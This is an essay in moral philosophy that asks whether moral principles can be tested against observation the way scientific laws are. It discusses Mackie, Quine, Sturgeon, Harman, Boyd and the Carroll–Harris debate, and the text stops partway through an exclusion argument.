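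A failed search is evidence that something does not exist only if the search would probably have found it if it did. If astronomers point a good telescope at the place where a planet should be and see nothing, they have reason to doubt that it exists. Particle physicists' failure to find moral laws tells us little about whether there are any, unless such laws would affect particles. Harman's challenge, that moral facts explain nothing we observe, is a better argument from the success of science against moral realism.

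### Stones and promises

In "Nature", an essay published in 1874, the year after his death, John Stuart Mill argued that the word "law" has two meanings. The laws of motion and gravitation concern what is, and Mill took them to be simply observed regularities. The criminal law and the law of justice concern what ought to be, or what somebody thinks or commands about it. This is why a person can break a promise but a stone cannot disobey the law of gravitation. Mill criticized Montesquieu for treating it as a puzzle that matter keeps its laws more strictly than people keep theirs, when things always are what they are and people are not always what they ought to be.

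Mill concluded that it makes no sense to tell people to obey physical laws, because they cannot do anything else. A man who forgets that gunpowder explodes and blows himself up has still obeyed the law he disregarded. This is a good objection to anyone who tries to derive duties from physics. David Hume had already complained that writers on morality move from what is to what ought to be without explaining how. But philosophers can think moral laws are like physical laws without deriving one from the other.

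Physical and moral laws also differ in what happens when events do not fit them. Elizabeth Anscombe compared a man's shopping list with a list that a detective makes of what he buys. If the man comes home with margarine and both lists say butter, the shopper has made a mistake in what he bought, and the detective has made a mistake in what he wrote. A law of physics is like the detective's list. If an unsupported stone hung in mid-air and nothing was interfering, physicists would have to revise the law. A moral law is like the shopping list. If a man breaks his promise, people blame him, and they would not give up the law even if everyone broke promises. When someone says that a dropped stone ought to land within three seconds, "ought" only means that it probably will.

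People's conduct cannot falsify a moral law, but this is not a serious problem, because moral laws do not predict conduct. The law against breaking promises is about whether doing so is wrong, not how often people do it. A counterexample would be a case where breaking a promise was not wrong. Breaking a promise made under threat may be one, and philosophers do qualify the law to allow for such cases.

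A man can break his promise, but if the moral law against doing so is true, he cannot make it right. In this sense, nobody can disobey a moral law any more than a stone can disobey gravity. On this reading, a moral law describes which acts are wrong, just as a physical law describes how bodies move.

A critic may object that a description of which acts are wrong does not tell anyone what to do. The realist can reply that if an act is wrong, people have reason not to do it, so the same statement both describes and prescribes. Mackie thinks no fact could do this, but he bases that view on the argument from queerness, not on the fact that people break promises. This difference between moral and physical laws therefore does not refute the comparison by itself. It does show that moral laws are about what ought to happen, which makes them harder to check than physical laws. Nobody can measure the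 wrongness of a broken promise, whereas physicists can see where a stone lands without assuming the law of gravitation.

### Are norms of evidence any less strange?

Mackie advised his opponents to look for "companions in guilt", other things people believe in that face the same objection. Cowie and Rowland explain that anyone who replies this way must show that Mackie's argument would also rule out the companion, and that giving up the companion would be unacceptable.

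Colour was a popular comparison in the 1980s and 1990s. John McDowell argued that colours depend on how people see, yet people can still be wrong about them, as when someone thinks a red rose is blue. Moral values might likewise depend on human responses and still be objective. But a thing's colour does not oblige anyone to do anything, and accepting the comparison means giving up the claim that moral truths are mind-independent.

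Terence Cuneo chose norms of evidence instead. If every test indicates that a patient has measles, his doctor ought to believe he does, whatever she would prefer to believe. This looks like an objective demand. If such demands are too strange to exist, nobody has any reason to believe what the evidence supports, and so nobody has any reason to believe Mackie's theory. Scientists depend on such norms whenever they reject a hypothesis because the data count against it. Kaufman makes a similar point against Carroll, who urges readers in his book to weigh evidence correctly.

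The best answer to this is that norms of evidence reduce to something less strange. When we say that the tests are a reason to believe the patient has measles, we may only mean that they make measles very likely. A doctor who admitted that the tests made measles almost certain, but denied having any reason to believe the patient had it, would seem not to understand her own words. By contrast, a torturer who admitted that his victim was in agony, but denied having any reason to stop, would be monstrous but not confused about language. If the doctor needs a further reason to care about the truth, her wish to cure her patient can supply it. The error theorist Richard Joyce thinks that reasons for belief depend on aims in this way and that moral reasons could not.

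On this view, Mackie can argue for his theory without contradicting himself. He offers premises that make his conclusion likely, and people who want to know the truth will consider them. But the view has an odd consequence. Suppose a woman believes her horoscope because it comforts her, and the belief never harms her. Cuneo can say she ought not to believe it, but Joyce can say only that it is probably false, unless one of her aims gives her a reason to care. Science does not seem to need more than this, because scientists already want true theories.

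But the word "likely" may contain a hidden norm. The sun has risen every day so far, and most people expect it to rise tomorrow. Someone could accept the same observations and expect darkness instead, without contradicting anything she has seen. If her expectation is unreasonable because the evidence *ought* to make her expect a sunrise, then the reduction has failed. Cuneo's argument keeps some force until critics can explain, without using such an "ought", what makes one way of weighing evidence better than another.

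A critic can also accept the comparison and draw the opposite conclusion. Bart Streumer and, at one time, Jonas Olson defended an error theory of reasons for belief as well as of moral reasons. This position is consistent, but people who accept it must give up the view that there are reasons for belief, which they are surer of than any premise in Mackie's argument.

Guy Fletcher, who thinks that norms of evidence do reduce to facts about truth, suggests self-interest as a better companion to morality. If there are no objective demands, perhaps nothing is ever good for anyone, and nobody has a reason to protect their own future health. Wouter Kalf answers that if reasons for belief reduce to facts about truth, self-interest may reduce to facts about pleasure. He adds that people could stop believing in reasons of self-interest and still argue, which is harder to say about reasons for belief.

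Even if one of these replies succeeds, it only removes an objection to moral laws. Lillehammer points out that logic and evidence might objectively require only consistency, and Gibbard's Caligula is perfectly consistent. Joyce adds that error theorists have other arguments, including Mackie's argument from disagreement, that do not apply to evidence in the same way.

### What critics put in place of moral law

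Someone who stops believing in moral laws still has to decide how to treat other people. Mackie spends most of the rest of his book on which moral principles people should adopt. He thinks human sympathies are limited and that morality helps make up for this, so people have good reason to keep it as a human invention. Error theory does not imply that everything is permitted, because if there are no moral facts, there are no facts about what is morally permitted either.

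On the usual reading, Mackie held that moral values could exist only if they were objective. Selim Berker disputes this reading in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*. If Berker is right, Mackie's denial of objective values leaves room for moral values of some other kind, and the advice in his later chapters is easier to understand. Mark Kalderon suggests that people may never have been committed to the literal truth of moral claims. Similarly, someone who says that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street is not mistaken about the history of London.

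Expressivists are non-cognitivists who think people voice attitudes when they make moral claims. A. J. Ayer wrote in the 1930s that telling someone he was wrong to steal is like telling him that he stole, in a tone of horror. This differs from saying "I disapprove of stealing", which is a statement about the speaker and is false if she does not disapprove. On Ayer's view there is no moral fact to report, so nothing strange has to exist. His view also explains why people who call stealing wrong usually try not to steal, since they are expressing an attitude against it.

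Expressivists have difficulty explaining how moral sentences work in logical arguments. A woman who says "If gambling is wrong, then running a casino is wrong" has not expressed disapproval of gambling. But if she adds "Gambling is wrong", it follows that running a casino is wrong. The inference is valid only if "gambling is wrong" means the same thing in both sentences, and Ayer's theory does not account for its meaning in the first. Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard have developed more complex theories to solve this problem, and philosophers still disagree about whether they succeed. Blackburn also thinks an expressivist can say that slavery would be wrong even if everyone approved of it, because in saying so she expresses her opposition to slavery in that imagined case too. She can therefore hold that moral principles apply to everyone while denying that they describe anything like a law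 of physics.

Relativists hold that moral claims can be true, but only relative to a framework. In a crude version, "Stealing is wrong" means that the speaker's community disapproves of stealing. A slave-owner whose community approved of slavery would then speak truly if he called slavery permissible. On Harman's version, the slave-owner and an abolitionist who condemns him can both speak truly, each relative to a different moral framework. But the abolitionist thinks she is denying that his claim is true at all.

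## Can moral principles be tested against the world?

If the slave-owner and the abolitionist contradict each other, at most one of them is right, and we can ask what observation would show which. The American philosopher W. V. Quine (1978), in *On the Nature of Moral Values*, thought that observation could not settle such questions as it settles scientific ones. He begins with a dog that takes no notice of a turnip behind a tree, either because it does not know the turnip is there or because it does not want one. The dog could find the turnip by walking round the tree, but nothing it saw there could show that it ought to want one.

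Quine thought that values come partly from natural likes and dislikes and partly from training. Children learn that certain conduct brings rewards, and in time they value it for its own sake. Because societies train their children differently, people disagree about values. People who disagree about a fact can test a prediction, and the result does not depend on what they expected. But Quine wrote that "we can judge the morality of an act only by our moral standards themselves", and he called this the "methodological infirmity" of ethics.

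Alican (2021), in *Quine on Ethics*, finds several claims in this charge and argues that they all depend on the role of observation. One concerns truth. Because observation keeps scientific theories in touch with the world, scientists can still say that a true theory is one that corresponds to the facts. Moralists can say only that a set of moral beliefs is coherent, and a slave-owner's beliefs may be as coherent as an abolitionist's.

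### Outrage, cruelty and rabbits

*Morton White's Moral Pragmatism* (Sinclair, 2011) reconstructs an exchange in which Quine explained what he meant by observation to Morton White, once his colleague at Harvard. White thought that moral beliefs face an independent test because they can clash with people's feelings. Suppose a woman believes that taking a human life is always wrong and that every living fetus is a human being. She has an abortion. Her beliefs imply that she has done wrong, but she feels that she has not. White compares her to a chemist who expects litmus paper to look red and sees green. The chemist has to give up his hypothesis or another assumption behind his prediction, unless he decides that his eyes deceived him. The woman might likewise decide that a fetus is not a human being, that taking a human life is not always wrong, or that her feeling is mistaken.

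Quine replied that emotions are not like sensations. We test scientific theories against sentences such as "It's raining" and "That's a rabbit", which everyone present who speaks the language will accept or reject on the spot. He considered the moral sentence "That's outrageous" and supposed that everyone who saw someone beating a disabled man would say it. But people also say it of many other acts, where their verdict often depends on facts that some witnesses do not know. If a woman takes a coat from a hook in a restaurant and walks out, only someone who knows whose coat it is can tell whether to be outraged.

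White answered that this is a difference of degree. Scientists who say "That's green" because an instrument shows a certain wavelength also rely on knowledge that most people lack. Quine later accepted that no observation is entirely free of theory, and Sinclair concludes that Quine had no good reason to rule out moral observations. But Sinclair does not think feelings can play the role White gave them, because on White's own account they depend heavily on a person's existing moral beliefs. The woman might have felt guilty if she had grown up among people who regard abortion as murder, but the litmus paper would have looked green to her wherever she grew up.

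Owen Flanagan thought that Quine had chosen a poor example because "outrageous" is too general a word. People who watch a man torturing someone will agree that he is being cruel almost as readily as they agree that something is a rabbit. Jay Campbell objected that even "cruel" depends on what the witnesses know. A surgeon who has to operate without anaesthetic after a shipwreck might look cruel to a bystander who did not understand what he was doing. Sinclair suggests the simpler sentence "That's bad", which small children can begin to learn just from their parents' reactions to things they see together.

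Children probably do learn it that way, but this supports Quine as much as his critics. A child in ancient Athens learned the word for "bad" from parents who saw nothing bad in a slave market. If people in a society agree at a glance because they were all trained the same way, their agreement reflects that society's standards, and Quine's complaint was that people have nothing else to judge by.

Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) reports Sturgeon's reply that false theories lead to false observations in science too. An eighteenth-century chemist who watched a candle burn may have thought he saw phlogiston escaping. But weighing metals could still surprise him, because they gain weight when they burn. Moral experience can also surprise people. A magistrate who approves of flogging may attend one and find that he can no longer approve. This kind of case best supports White.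 But another magistrate may watch the same flogging with satisfaction. Anyone who doubts the chemist's result can weigh the metal again, but the two magistrates may have nothing left to observe.

Flanagan also proposed that practice could do for ethics what observation does for science. People can test a theory of the good life by living according to it and seeing how well it works. Suppose a school stops beating its pupils and finds that they learn just as much and are happier. This result is good evidence against the view that children learn only if they are beaten. But it supports the new policy only if learning and happiness are worth having, which the school did not test. As *On Gibson's Defence of Quinean Ethics* (Oyedola and Oyedola, 2012) recounts, Quine's defender Roger Gibson objected that practice can show whether a means achieves an end but leaves ultimate ends unjustified.

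Oyedola and Oyedola think Gibson is right about Flanagan, but they still reject Quine's charge. They argue that ethics and natural science have different goals and methods, so ranking one below the other is a mistake. A Kantian could welcome this answer, but it doesn't help Boyd, whose case for realism depends on the comparison with science.

### Uranus and Ann

Flanagan also complained that Quine had forgotten his own best-known doctrine. In the 1950s Quine had argued that we test statements against experience together, not one at a time, and the physicist Pierre Duhem had earlier said much the same about physics. According to Fairweather's *Duhem–Quine virtue epistemology*, the Duhem–Quine thesis is that nobody can test a scientific hypothesis in isolation. Every test also assumes at least one auxiliary hypothesis, an extra assumption needed to draw an observable prediction from a theory.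 Sturgeon and David Brink, another naturalist realist, use this thesis to defend moral principles. Neither "Stealing is wrong" nor the law of gravitation predicts anything on its own.

They are right about gravitation, and Yasenchuk (1995) accepts this in *A Critique of Assimilative Moral Realism*. Newton's formula for the force between two bodies is Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Astronomers can't work out where Uranus will be next March from this formula alone. They also need to know how Uranus is moving now and which bodies are pulling on it. In the early nineteenth century, they assumed that only the sun and the known planets noticeably affected it, and Uranus strayed from the path they had calculated.

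Newton's laws, together with the assumption that only the known planets affect Uranus, imply a certain path for it. If Uranus does not follow that path, the laws or the assumption must be false, but its position does not show which. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England kept the laws, gave up the assumption, and calculated where an unknown planet would have to be. In September 1846 Johann Galle, in Berlin, searched the part of the sky that Le Verrier had indicated and found Neptune the same night, within one degree of the predicted place.

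Suppose Ann looks after the bank account of an elderly neighbour who trusts her. The table compares her case with that of Uranus.

| | Uranus | Ann |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Principle under test | Newton's laws of motion and gravitation | A good person does not steal from someone who trusts her |
| Auxiliary hypothesis | Only the sun and the known planets noticeably affect Uranus | Ann is a good person |
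| Prediction | Uranus will follow the calculated path | Ann will not steal from her neighbour |
| Observation | Uranus strays from the path | Bank records show that Ann spent £3,000 of his money on a holiday |
| Likely revision | There is another planet | Ann is not a good person after all |
| Further check | A telescope shows Neptune | A former employer reports that she faked her expenses |

Brink's own example has the same form. If good people keep their promises even at great cost to themselves, and Zenobia is a good person, then Zenobia will keep a costly promise to Zelda. Observers can wait and see whether she does.

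The auxiliary hypothesis is not always at fault. Le Verrier later tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit by proposing another unseen planet, which he called Vulcan. Nobody found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained the oddity with a new theory of gravity. People sometimes revise moral principles in a similar way. Suppose an American in 1850 believes that a good person never breaks the law, and then learns that the best woman he knows hides runaway slaves in her barn. If he is surer of her goodness than of his principle, he will give up the principle.

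### Why nonsense passes the same test

The philosopher Nick Zangwill objected that passing this test proves very little. As Lenman reports it, moral judgments do have observable consequences when combined with auxiliary hypotheses, but so does any amount of rubbish. Yasenchuk discusses an example from the philosopher Jobe. Someone claims that whenever a person is happy on a Sunday, the Absolute is smiling on him, and that anyone on whom the Absolute smiles will be happy the next day. Together, these claims imply that people who are happy on Sunday will be happy on Monday. If Jones is happy on Sunday and miserable on Monday, at least one of the claims is false, but we have learned nothing about the Absolute.

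Yasenchuk replies that if talk of the Absolute is nonsense, nothing follows from it, so the example fails. That is a fair point about the example, but it doesn't answer Zangwill's objection. If the claims were about an invisible goblin instead, they would be meaningful, but the test would still be worthless, because nobody has a separate way to find out when the goblin is smiling.

Zangwill therefore also requires the evidence for the auxiliary hypothesis to be adequately independent of the principle under test. Lenman traces this requirement to philosophers of science including Philip Kitcher. The discovery of Neptune meets it, because Galle did not need the law of gravitation to see a point of light that was missing from his star chart. If astronomers had believed in the new planet only because Newton's laws required one, the planet could not have counted as evidence for those laws.

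The evidence about Ann only partly meets the requirement. Before the theft, her neighbours may have noticed that she was patient with her children and visited people in hospital. They could judge from this that she was good without using the principle about stealing, and Yasenchuk accepts that people could judge Zenobia in the same way without considering her promises. But the neighbours still needed other moral principles, for instance that patience and kindness are good.

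Brink can answer that astronomers also rely on other parts of physics, such as optics, and that nobody tests all of physics at once. This is true, but people can check a telescope without knowing any physics. A sailor can use it to read the name on a distant ship, then check the name when the ship comes in. A person who doubts every moral principle has no comparable way to check that kindness is good.

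A rival morality can pass the same kind of test as Brink's. The members of a gang might call a man good if he is ruthless, and hold that a good man takes whatever he can get. Bert has robbed two banks and betrayed his brother, so they consider him good and predict that he will steal from any old man who trusts him with money. Bert does so, which confirms their prediction. In each case the observations support a claim about character, that kind people tend to be honest or that ruthless people tend to steal. Neither prediction depends on whether kind or ruthless people deserve to be called good.

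Yasenchuk adds that a successful prediction supports a theory only if the theory is part of the best explanation of what happened. Zenobia's upbringing may be enough to explain why she keeps her promise, without mentioning her goodness. Harman raised this kind of doubt when he compared moral judgments with a physicist's observation of a track in a cloud chamber.

Principles about what makes acts wrong are even harder to test than principles about good people. Sturgeon's example is the utilitarian principle that an act is wrong if and only if the agent could have done something else that would have produced a greater balance of pleasure over pain. He adds the assumption that deliberately killing a human being is always wrong. Together these imply that whenever someone deliberately kills a human being, they could have done something else with better results. Historians might find an exception,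 perhaps the assassination of a tyrant.

Such an exception would count against utilitarianism only if people had separate grounds for thinking that killing is always wrong. A Kantian has such grounds, because she thinks that killing treats a person as a mere means. Yasenchuk points out that someone who thinks only pleasure and pain can make an act wrong has to reject those grounds, and so cannot test his own theory this way. A chemist testing whether water expands when it freezes avoids this problem because he can identify water by its other properties.

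The utilitarian could instead appeal to a firm, considered judgment that killing is wrong. For the test to work, he would have to trust this judgment more than he trusts utilitarianism. Yasenchuk thinks the method would then apply only to principles that are untenable anyway. This goes too far, because a principle can be plausible and still be less certain than, say, the judgment that torture for fun is wrong. But someone who rejects a principle for this reason has tested it against another moral judgment, as Quine said he must.

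Sturgeon's example also implies that a person who was sure of both utilitarianism and the wrongness of killing could conclude, without any historical research, that no assassination has ever had the best results. Hardly anyone would accept such reasoning as evidence about history. In *Science's Immunity to Moral Refutation*, Barber (2013) starts from the more general point that moral convictions do not seem to count as evidence against scientific claims they conflict with. Anti-realists can explain this easily, because they do not regard moral thinking as a reliable source of objective truths. Realists who liken moral principles to scientific hypotheses need another explanation, since evidence from one scientific field often counts against claims in another.

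*Ethical Evidence* considers the opposite thesis, that people can legitimately use ethical propositions as evidence about empirical matters. They seem to do so in everyday life. A friend of Ann's might have said at first that she was too good a person to have taken the money. One worry *Ethical Evidence* raises is whether our reasons for believing ethical propositions are independent enough for this purpose. The friend thought Ann was good because she had always been honest with him. Her honesty was already some evidence that she had not stolen, and calling her good added nothing to it.

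### Showing Plato and Aristotle the modern world

Boyd has a bolder answer to Quine. He says that observation plays the same part in moral reasoning as it does in science. If goodness is a cluster of things that meet human needs, anyone can observe it, as when a hungry child gets enough to eat. Lenman explains why Boyd needs this answer. Boyd trusts moral intuitions only in the way he trusts scientists' trained hunches, which draw on well-tested theories. So the beliefs behind moral intuitions must also have been tested against something other than more intuitions. Boyd thinks the history of moral and political life has tested them, and that moral inquiry, like chemistry, has a record of success.

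Lenman doubts that anyone could recognize this success without already sharing the morality it is supposed to confirm. He imagines telling Plato and Aristotle about aeroplanes, computers, space travel and modern medicine. They would surely conclude that there is some truth in modern science, because even without knowing modern mechanics they know that flying is hard.

On moral progress, the hosts report that slavery is now illegal almost everywhere and that democracy has spread across much of the world. Aristotle, who approved of slavery, would not see the first change as progress, and Plato, who deplored democracy, would be appalled by the second. Lenman adds that history could have gone the other way. If people had come to like slavery more and practised it more widely, they would now see that history as moral progress. Almost any change in a society's moral outlook looks like an improvement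 to people who have the new outlook.

A naturalist's best reply is to look for evidence that Plato and Aristotle would have had to accept. Aristotle defended slavery partly on the factual claim that some people are slaves by nature, because they cannot deliberate properly for themselves and are better off under a master. A naturalist could answer this claim with the example of Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in 1838 and became one of the most famous writers and speakers in the United States, and of the millions of other people who ran their own lives once they were free.

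They could also mention revolts. Railton's theory implies that a society that disregards the interests of some group is likely to suffer unrest, and nobody has to disapprove of slavery to count rebellions. Aristotle himself remarked in the *Politics* that the helots, who farmed the land for Sparta, were always lying in wait for their masters' misfortunes. *Moral Explanations* gives "The injustice of slavery contributed to its demise" as an example of what a historian might say, and a naturalist could offer Aristotle this explanation of facts he already knew.

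This reply counters part of Lenman's argument. A moral outlook includes beliefs about what people need and what they can do, and evidence can refute those beliefs for people of any outlook. Plato, for instance, thought democracy tends to turn into tyranny, and the record of modern democracies is evidence about whether he was right. So an outsider need not regard every change of moral outlook as equally arbitrary.

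But Aristotle could give up his theory of natural slaves and still approve of slavery, and no number of rebellions would refute him. He might say that the helots rebelled because the Spartans managed them badly. He might also say that citizens need leisure for politics and philosophy, and that this leisure is worth more than the freedom of the people who do the work.

Boyd comes close to accepting this. He suggests that a theory of the good amounts to conditional advice that anyone who wants to achieve the aims of moral practice should classify things as the theory does. He thinks the same is true of theories in chemistry. Lenman replies that there could be many classification schemes, each suited to different aims, and that a realist needs one set of aims to be correct. Lenman thinks that once people have agreed on what goodness is, the human sciences can work out how to bring it about.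 Observation can inform the discussion that leads to this agreement but cannot settle it.

### Carroll and Harris on experiments about values

The same dispute reached a wider public in February 2010, when Harris argued in a TED talk that morality is an undeveloped branch of science, because values are facts about the well-being of conscious creatures. Carroll replied in *The Moral Equivalent of the Parallel Postulate* by comparing two disagreements. If one person believes in the Big Bang and another thinks the universe has always looked much the same, the first can point to the background radiation that fills space and to the amounts of the light elements. Carroll then asked what data could decide between someone who thinks the highest good is individual autonomy and someone who thinks it is the greatest benefit to the group. They could measure which policy gives people more successful lives,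 but they would first have to agree on what a successful life is.

Carroll developed the argument in *You Can't Derive Ought from Is*. People disagree about what well-being is, and some of them do not think that the purpose of morality is to maximize it. He could imagine no experiment that would show whether consequentialism or a deontological theory is true. He also pointed out that people who agree to maximize well-being still have to decide how to combine one person's with another's. Suppose that scientists could measure it exactly, on a scale from 0 to 10, and that a government must choose between a future with 10 people at level 8 and a future with 15 people at level 6. The totals are:

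10 × 8 = 80

15 × 6 = 90

The larger population has more total well-being, but its average is only 6. Even with perfect measurements, the government does not know whether to go by the total or the average.

Harris answered in a HuffPost essay (2010). He agreed with Carroll that a claim can be factual even if nobody can check it, such as a claim about which books the ancient Library of Alexandria contained. So hard questions about combining well-being may have correct answers that nobody can find. This is possible, but the cases differ because we know what a visitor to the library would have had to look for, whereas the government in the example has no further fact to look for.

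Harris's best-known argument compares well-being to health. Nobody can define health precisely, and ideas about it change. One day people may think it unhealthy to be unable to regrow a lost limb. Yet scientists study health successfully, and nobody objects to medicine on the grounds that a man dying of gangrene might have a different idea of health. Harris thinks objections to a science of well-being are no better than this objection to medicine would be.

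The comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks well-being is too vague to study. It does less to show that people ought to promote well-being. Lenman imagines a doctor who wants medicine to aim at producing as many cancer cells as possible. Everyone would ignore him, but only because they want to be healthy, and that wish need not depend on any objective moral truth. Medicine also leaves some questions about value open. An oncologist can tell a patient that a treatment will probably give him six more months, most of them in pain, but he decides whether they are worth having. In ethics the benefit often goes to one person and the pain to another, so there is no single patient to ask.

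Like Cuneo, Harris argued that morality is no worse off than science, because chemists can show that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen only to people who already care about evidence and logic. Carroll had already replied to this in *You Can't Derive Ought from Is*, where his concern is disagreement among people who aren't radical sceptics. Utilitarians and their opponents can accept all the same standards of evidence and still disagree about morality, whereas cosmologists who accept those standards can at least say which observations would settle their dispute. In his HuffPost essay, Harris denies that scepticism about morality differs in this way from scepticism about science, but his example is a "physicist" whose only goal is to appease his dead ancestors, and such a man doesn't share scientists' standards of evidence.

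As for consequentialism, Harris suggested that experiments might show that people care about consequences even when they say they do not. Experiments probably would show this, but Ross also cared about consequences, and he thought that promises matter as well. Evidence about what people value would not show whether he was right.

In *Science and Morality*, Crisp (2010) agrees with those who think that Harris tried to derive an "ought" from an "is". But Crisp also considers what would follow if the right act were the one that maximizes well-being, and well-being were the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Psychologists' findings about pleasure and pain would then bear directly on what people ought to do. Harris and Carroll disagree about these assumptions.

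Harris also imagined a machine that would let everyone try every possible state of mind. Since human brains are so similar, he expected people to mostly agree about which states are wonderful and which are unbearable. They might well agree, but suppose the machine could give Carroll another hour in the best state only by putting a stranger through a minute of the worst. Carroll and Harris would both know exactly what each state is like but would still have to decide whether Carroll should have his hour.

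## Do moral facts explain anything we observe?

People test a moral principle by comparing it with other moral judgments. Those judgments could still be evidence, as a physicist's observations are, if moral facts helped cause them. Gilbert Harman argued in *Ethics and observation*, the first chapter of *The Nature of Morality* (1977), that moral facts do not seem to help cause our moral judgments.

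### From Room 306 to the cloud chamber

Harman begins with the principle that if you must choose between saving five people and saving one, you should save the five. Six accident victims arrive in an emergency room, and one is so badly hurt that saving him would take all the doctor's resources. She should let him die and save the others, which supports the principle. But suppose five patients each need a different organ, and a healthy man in hospital for routine tests is a match for all of them. The principle implies that the doctor should cut him up for his organs, but surely she must not, so the principle fails.

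The test compared a principle with people's feelings about an imagined case, so nobody had to perform a real operation. Physicists also do thought experiments, using a sense of what would happen that they acquired through long work with current theory, but they can do real experiments as well.

Harman allows that in one sense people can see that an act is wrong. A woman who turns a corner and finds children pouring petrol on a cat and setting it alight does not have to work out that this is wrong. Her reaction depends on moral views she already holds, but all observation depends on theory. Even to see that children are burning a cat, she must know what children, cats and petrol are. If an observation is any opinion that comes directly from perception, then there are moral observations, and they can conflict with a person's principles. She must then revise the principle or decide that she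 misjudged what she saw, as scientists sometimes do.

Science and ethics differ in what explains an observation. A physicist looks into a cloud chamber, a container of vapour in which fast charged particles leave visible trails, and thinks "There goes a proton". The proton caused the trail, the trail reflected light to his eye, and the light led to his thought. His training also helps explain the thought, since most people would have seen only a streak. But if his training explained the thought equally well without any proton, the thought would not be evidence for the proton or for the theory that describes protons.

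To explain why the woman thinks "That's wrong", we need to mention that children are burning a cat, that she can see them, and that she hates cruelty. Harman thinks we do not seem to need to add that the act is wrong. In the cloud chamber, the theory explains the proton, and the proton explains what the physicist sees. A moral law may explain why burning the cat is wrong, but the wrongness does not seem to affect what the woman sees.

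This difference can be hard to see because "observation" can mean either what the woman observes, namely that the act is wrong, or the event of her thinking so. The principle that causing needless suffering is wrong helps explain why the act is wrong, and if she is entitled to assume that the act is wrong, she can count its wrongness as evidence for the principle. But the principle does not seem to explain why she had the thought. Harman thinks scientific theories ultimately get their support from explaining observations in the second sense, as events.

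The children might have burned the cat because it was wrong. The wrongness would then seem to explain the act, and so what the woman saw. Harman answers that the children's belief that it was wrong explains the act, and they could have had that belief even if it was false.

### Averages, colours and watches

Harman does not conclude from this that there are no moral facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says there is empirical evidence for moral facts of a relative kind, and he aims to challenge realists to say how moral facts explain anything.

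One way to meet the challenge is to show that moral facts consist of other facts that do explain things. If the average American household has 2.5 members, this does not explain what visitors see at a particular house. But statisticians calculate the average from facts about particular households, and those facts do explain it. Similarly, scientists might explain why a lemon looks yellow by describing its surface, the light and the eye, without mentioning its colour. We would infer that the lemon's colour consists of facts like these, not that lemons have no colour.

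Harman finds it plausible that some evaluations describe natural facts. A good watch keeps accurate time, which explains why it agrees with the time announced on the radio. The case of the healthy man in Room 306 is harder, because his interests conflict with those of five others, and it is not obvious which natural fact makes it wrong to sacrifice him. Moral facts also lack a precise definition like the one statisticians have for averages. Colours lack one too, yet we still use them in explanations, as when we say that a cloth looks green because it is yellow and the light is blue. But Harman thinks we never gain anything by explaining a moral judgment in terms of what is actually right or wrong.

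In *Explanatory Challenges in Metaethics*, Schechter asks what general principle the challenge relies on. He proposes that people lose their justification for believing in a property if they have good reason to think that the best explanation of all their evidence does not involve it, unless the property's existence follows from the evidence itself. The principle cannot be the simpler one that people know only those facts that help explain their beliefs. A cook who sees a pot on a hot stove knows that the water will boil, though its boiling later does not explain why she believes it now.

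This principle is most damaging to non-naturalists. A naturalist who thinks the right act is the one that best satisfies people's preferences can point out that preferences explain a great deal. Shafer-Landau and Enoch think moral facts are something more than natural facts, so they have to say what we need the extra facts for.

### Sturgeon's counterfactual test

Nicholas Sturgeon replied that people often explain events by moral facts, and that many of these explanations are good. Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2022) discusses one of his examples, Midshipman Woodworth, who was supposed to lead the rescue of the Donner Party, a group of settlers trapped in the Sierra Nevada. Sturgeon says Woodworth failed them because he was "no damned good". Sturgeon also suggests that strong opposition to slavery arose in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, mainly in Britain, France and English-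 and French-speaking North America, because slavery in North America was much worse than earlier forms in Latin America.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* sets out the test that Sturgeon applies to such cases. If an assumption is completely irrelevant to explaining a fact, that fact would still have been true if the assumption had been false. We can therefore ask what would have happened if the moral facts had been different. If the children had not been doing anything wrong, they would not have been burning the cat, and the woman would not have condemned them. If Hitler had not been depraved, he would not have ordered the Holocaust. If slavery had been less bad, it would have caused less suffering, and the movement against it would probably have grown more slowly.

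In each case Sturgeon changes the natural facts along with the moral ones, because two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. The answers still depend on evidence. A man who hates children and condemns whatever they enjoy would also have condemned them for stroking the cat, so the wrongness of burning it does not explain his judgment. The explanation of the antislavery movement could also be false, because many historians doubt that slavery was milder in Latin America. Sugar planters in Brazil worked vast numbers of people to death.

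Harman may have had a different question in mind: if the children had burned the cat exactly as they did, but this had not been wrong, would the woman still have thought it was? Sturgeon grants that she might. But he thinks this could only happen if our moral views were wildly mistaken, and that a physicist could be misled in the same way. If physics were so mistaken that trails in cloud chambers had nothing to do with protons, a physicist with the usual training would still look at a trail and think he saw a proton.

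This parallel leaves out an important difference. Without protons, physicists would have to find something else that causes the trails and makes them curve in a magnetic field, but we could explain everything about the burning cat and the horrified woman even if there were no such thing as wrongness.

The first version of the test, in which the natural facts change too, is too easy to pass. Imagine an invisible goblin who by nature disapproves of every act of pointless cruelty and of nothing else. If the goblin had not disapproved of what the children did, it would not have been cruel, and the woman would not have condemned it. So the goblin's disapproval passes the test, although it has nothing to do with why she condemned them. If Sturgeon objects that there is no goblin, a believer in the goblin could assume for the sake of argument that it exists, just as Sturgeon assumes that there are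 moral facts. Sturgeon's assumption is fair if he only wants to show that moral facts, if they exist, can be relevant. But to give people a reason to believe in them, he has to show that explanations are worse without them.

### The exclusion argument

Many explanations that mention a moral fact seem to work just as well without it. Schechter suggests that Hitler's racism, paranoia and megalomania explain what he did, and that the suffering slavery caused explains the opposition to it. Philosophers call the resulting argument an exclusion argument, because one explanation leaves no room for another. Applied to the cat, it runs as follows:

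1. The pain that the children caused for fun, together with the woman's psychology, is enough to explain why she thought the act was wrong.
2. If the act's wrongness is a further fact, it adds nothing to this explanation.
3. We have no reason to believe in further facts that add nothing to our explanations.
4. So if the act's wrongness is a further fact, we have no reason to believe in it.

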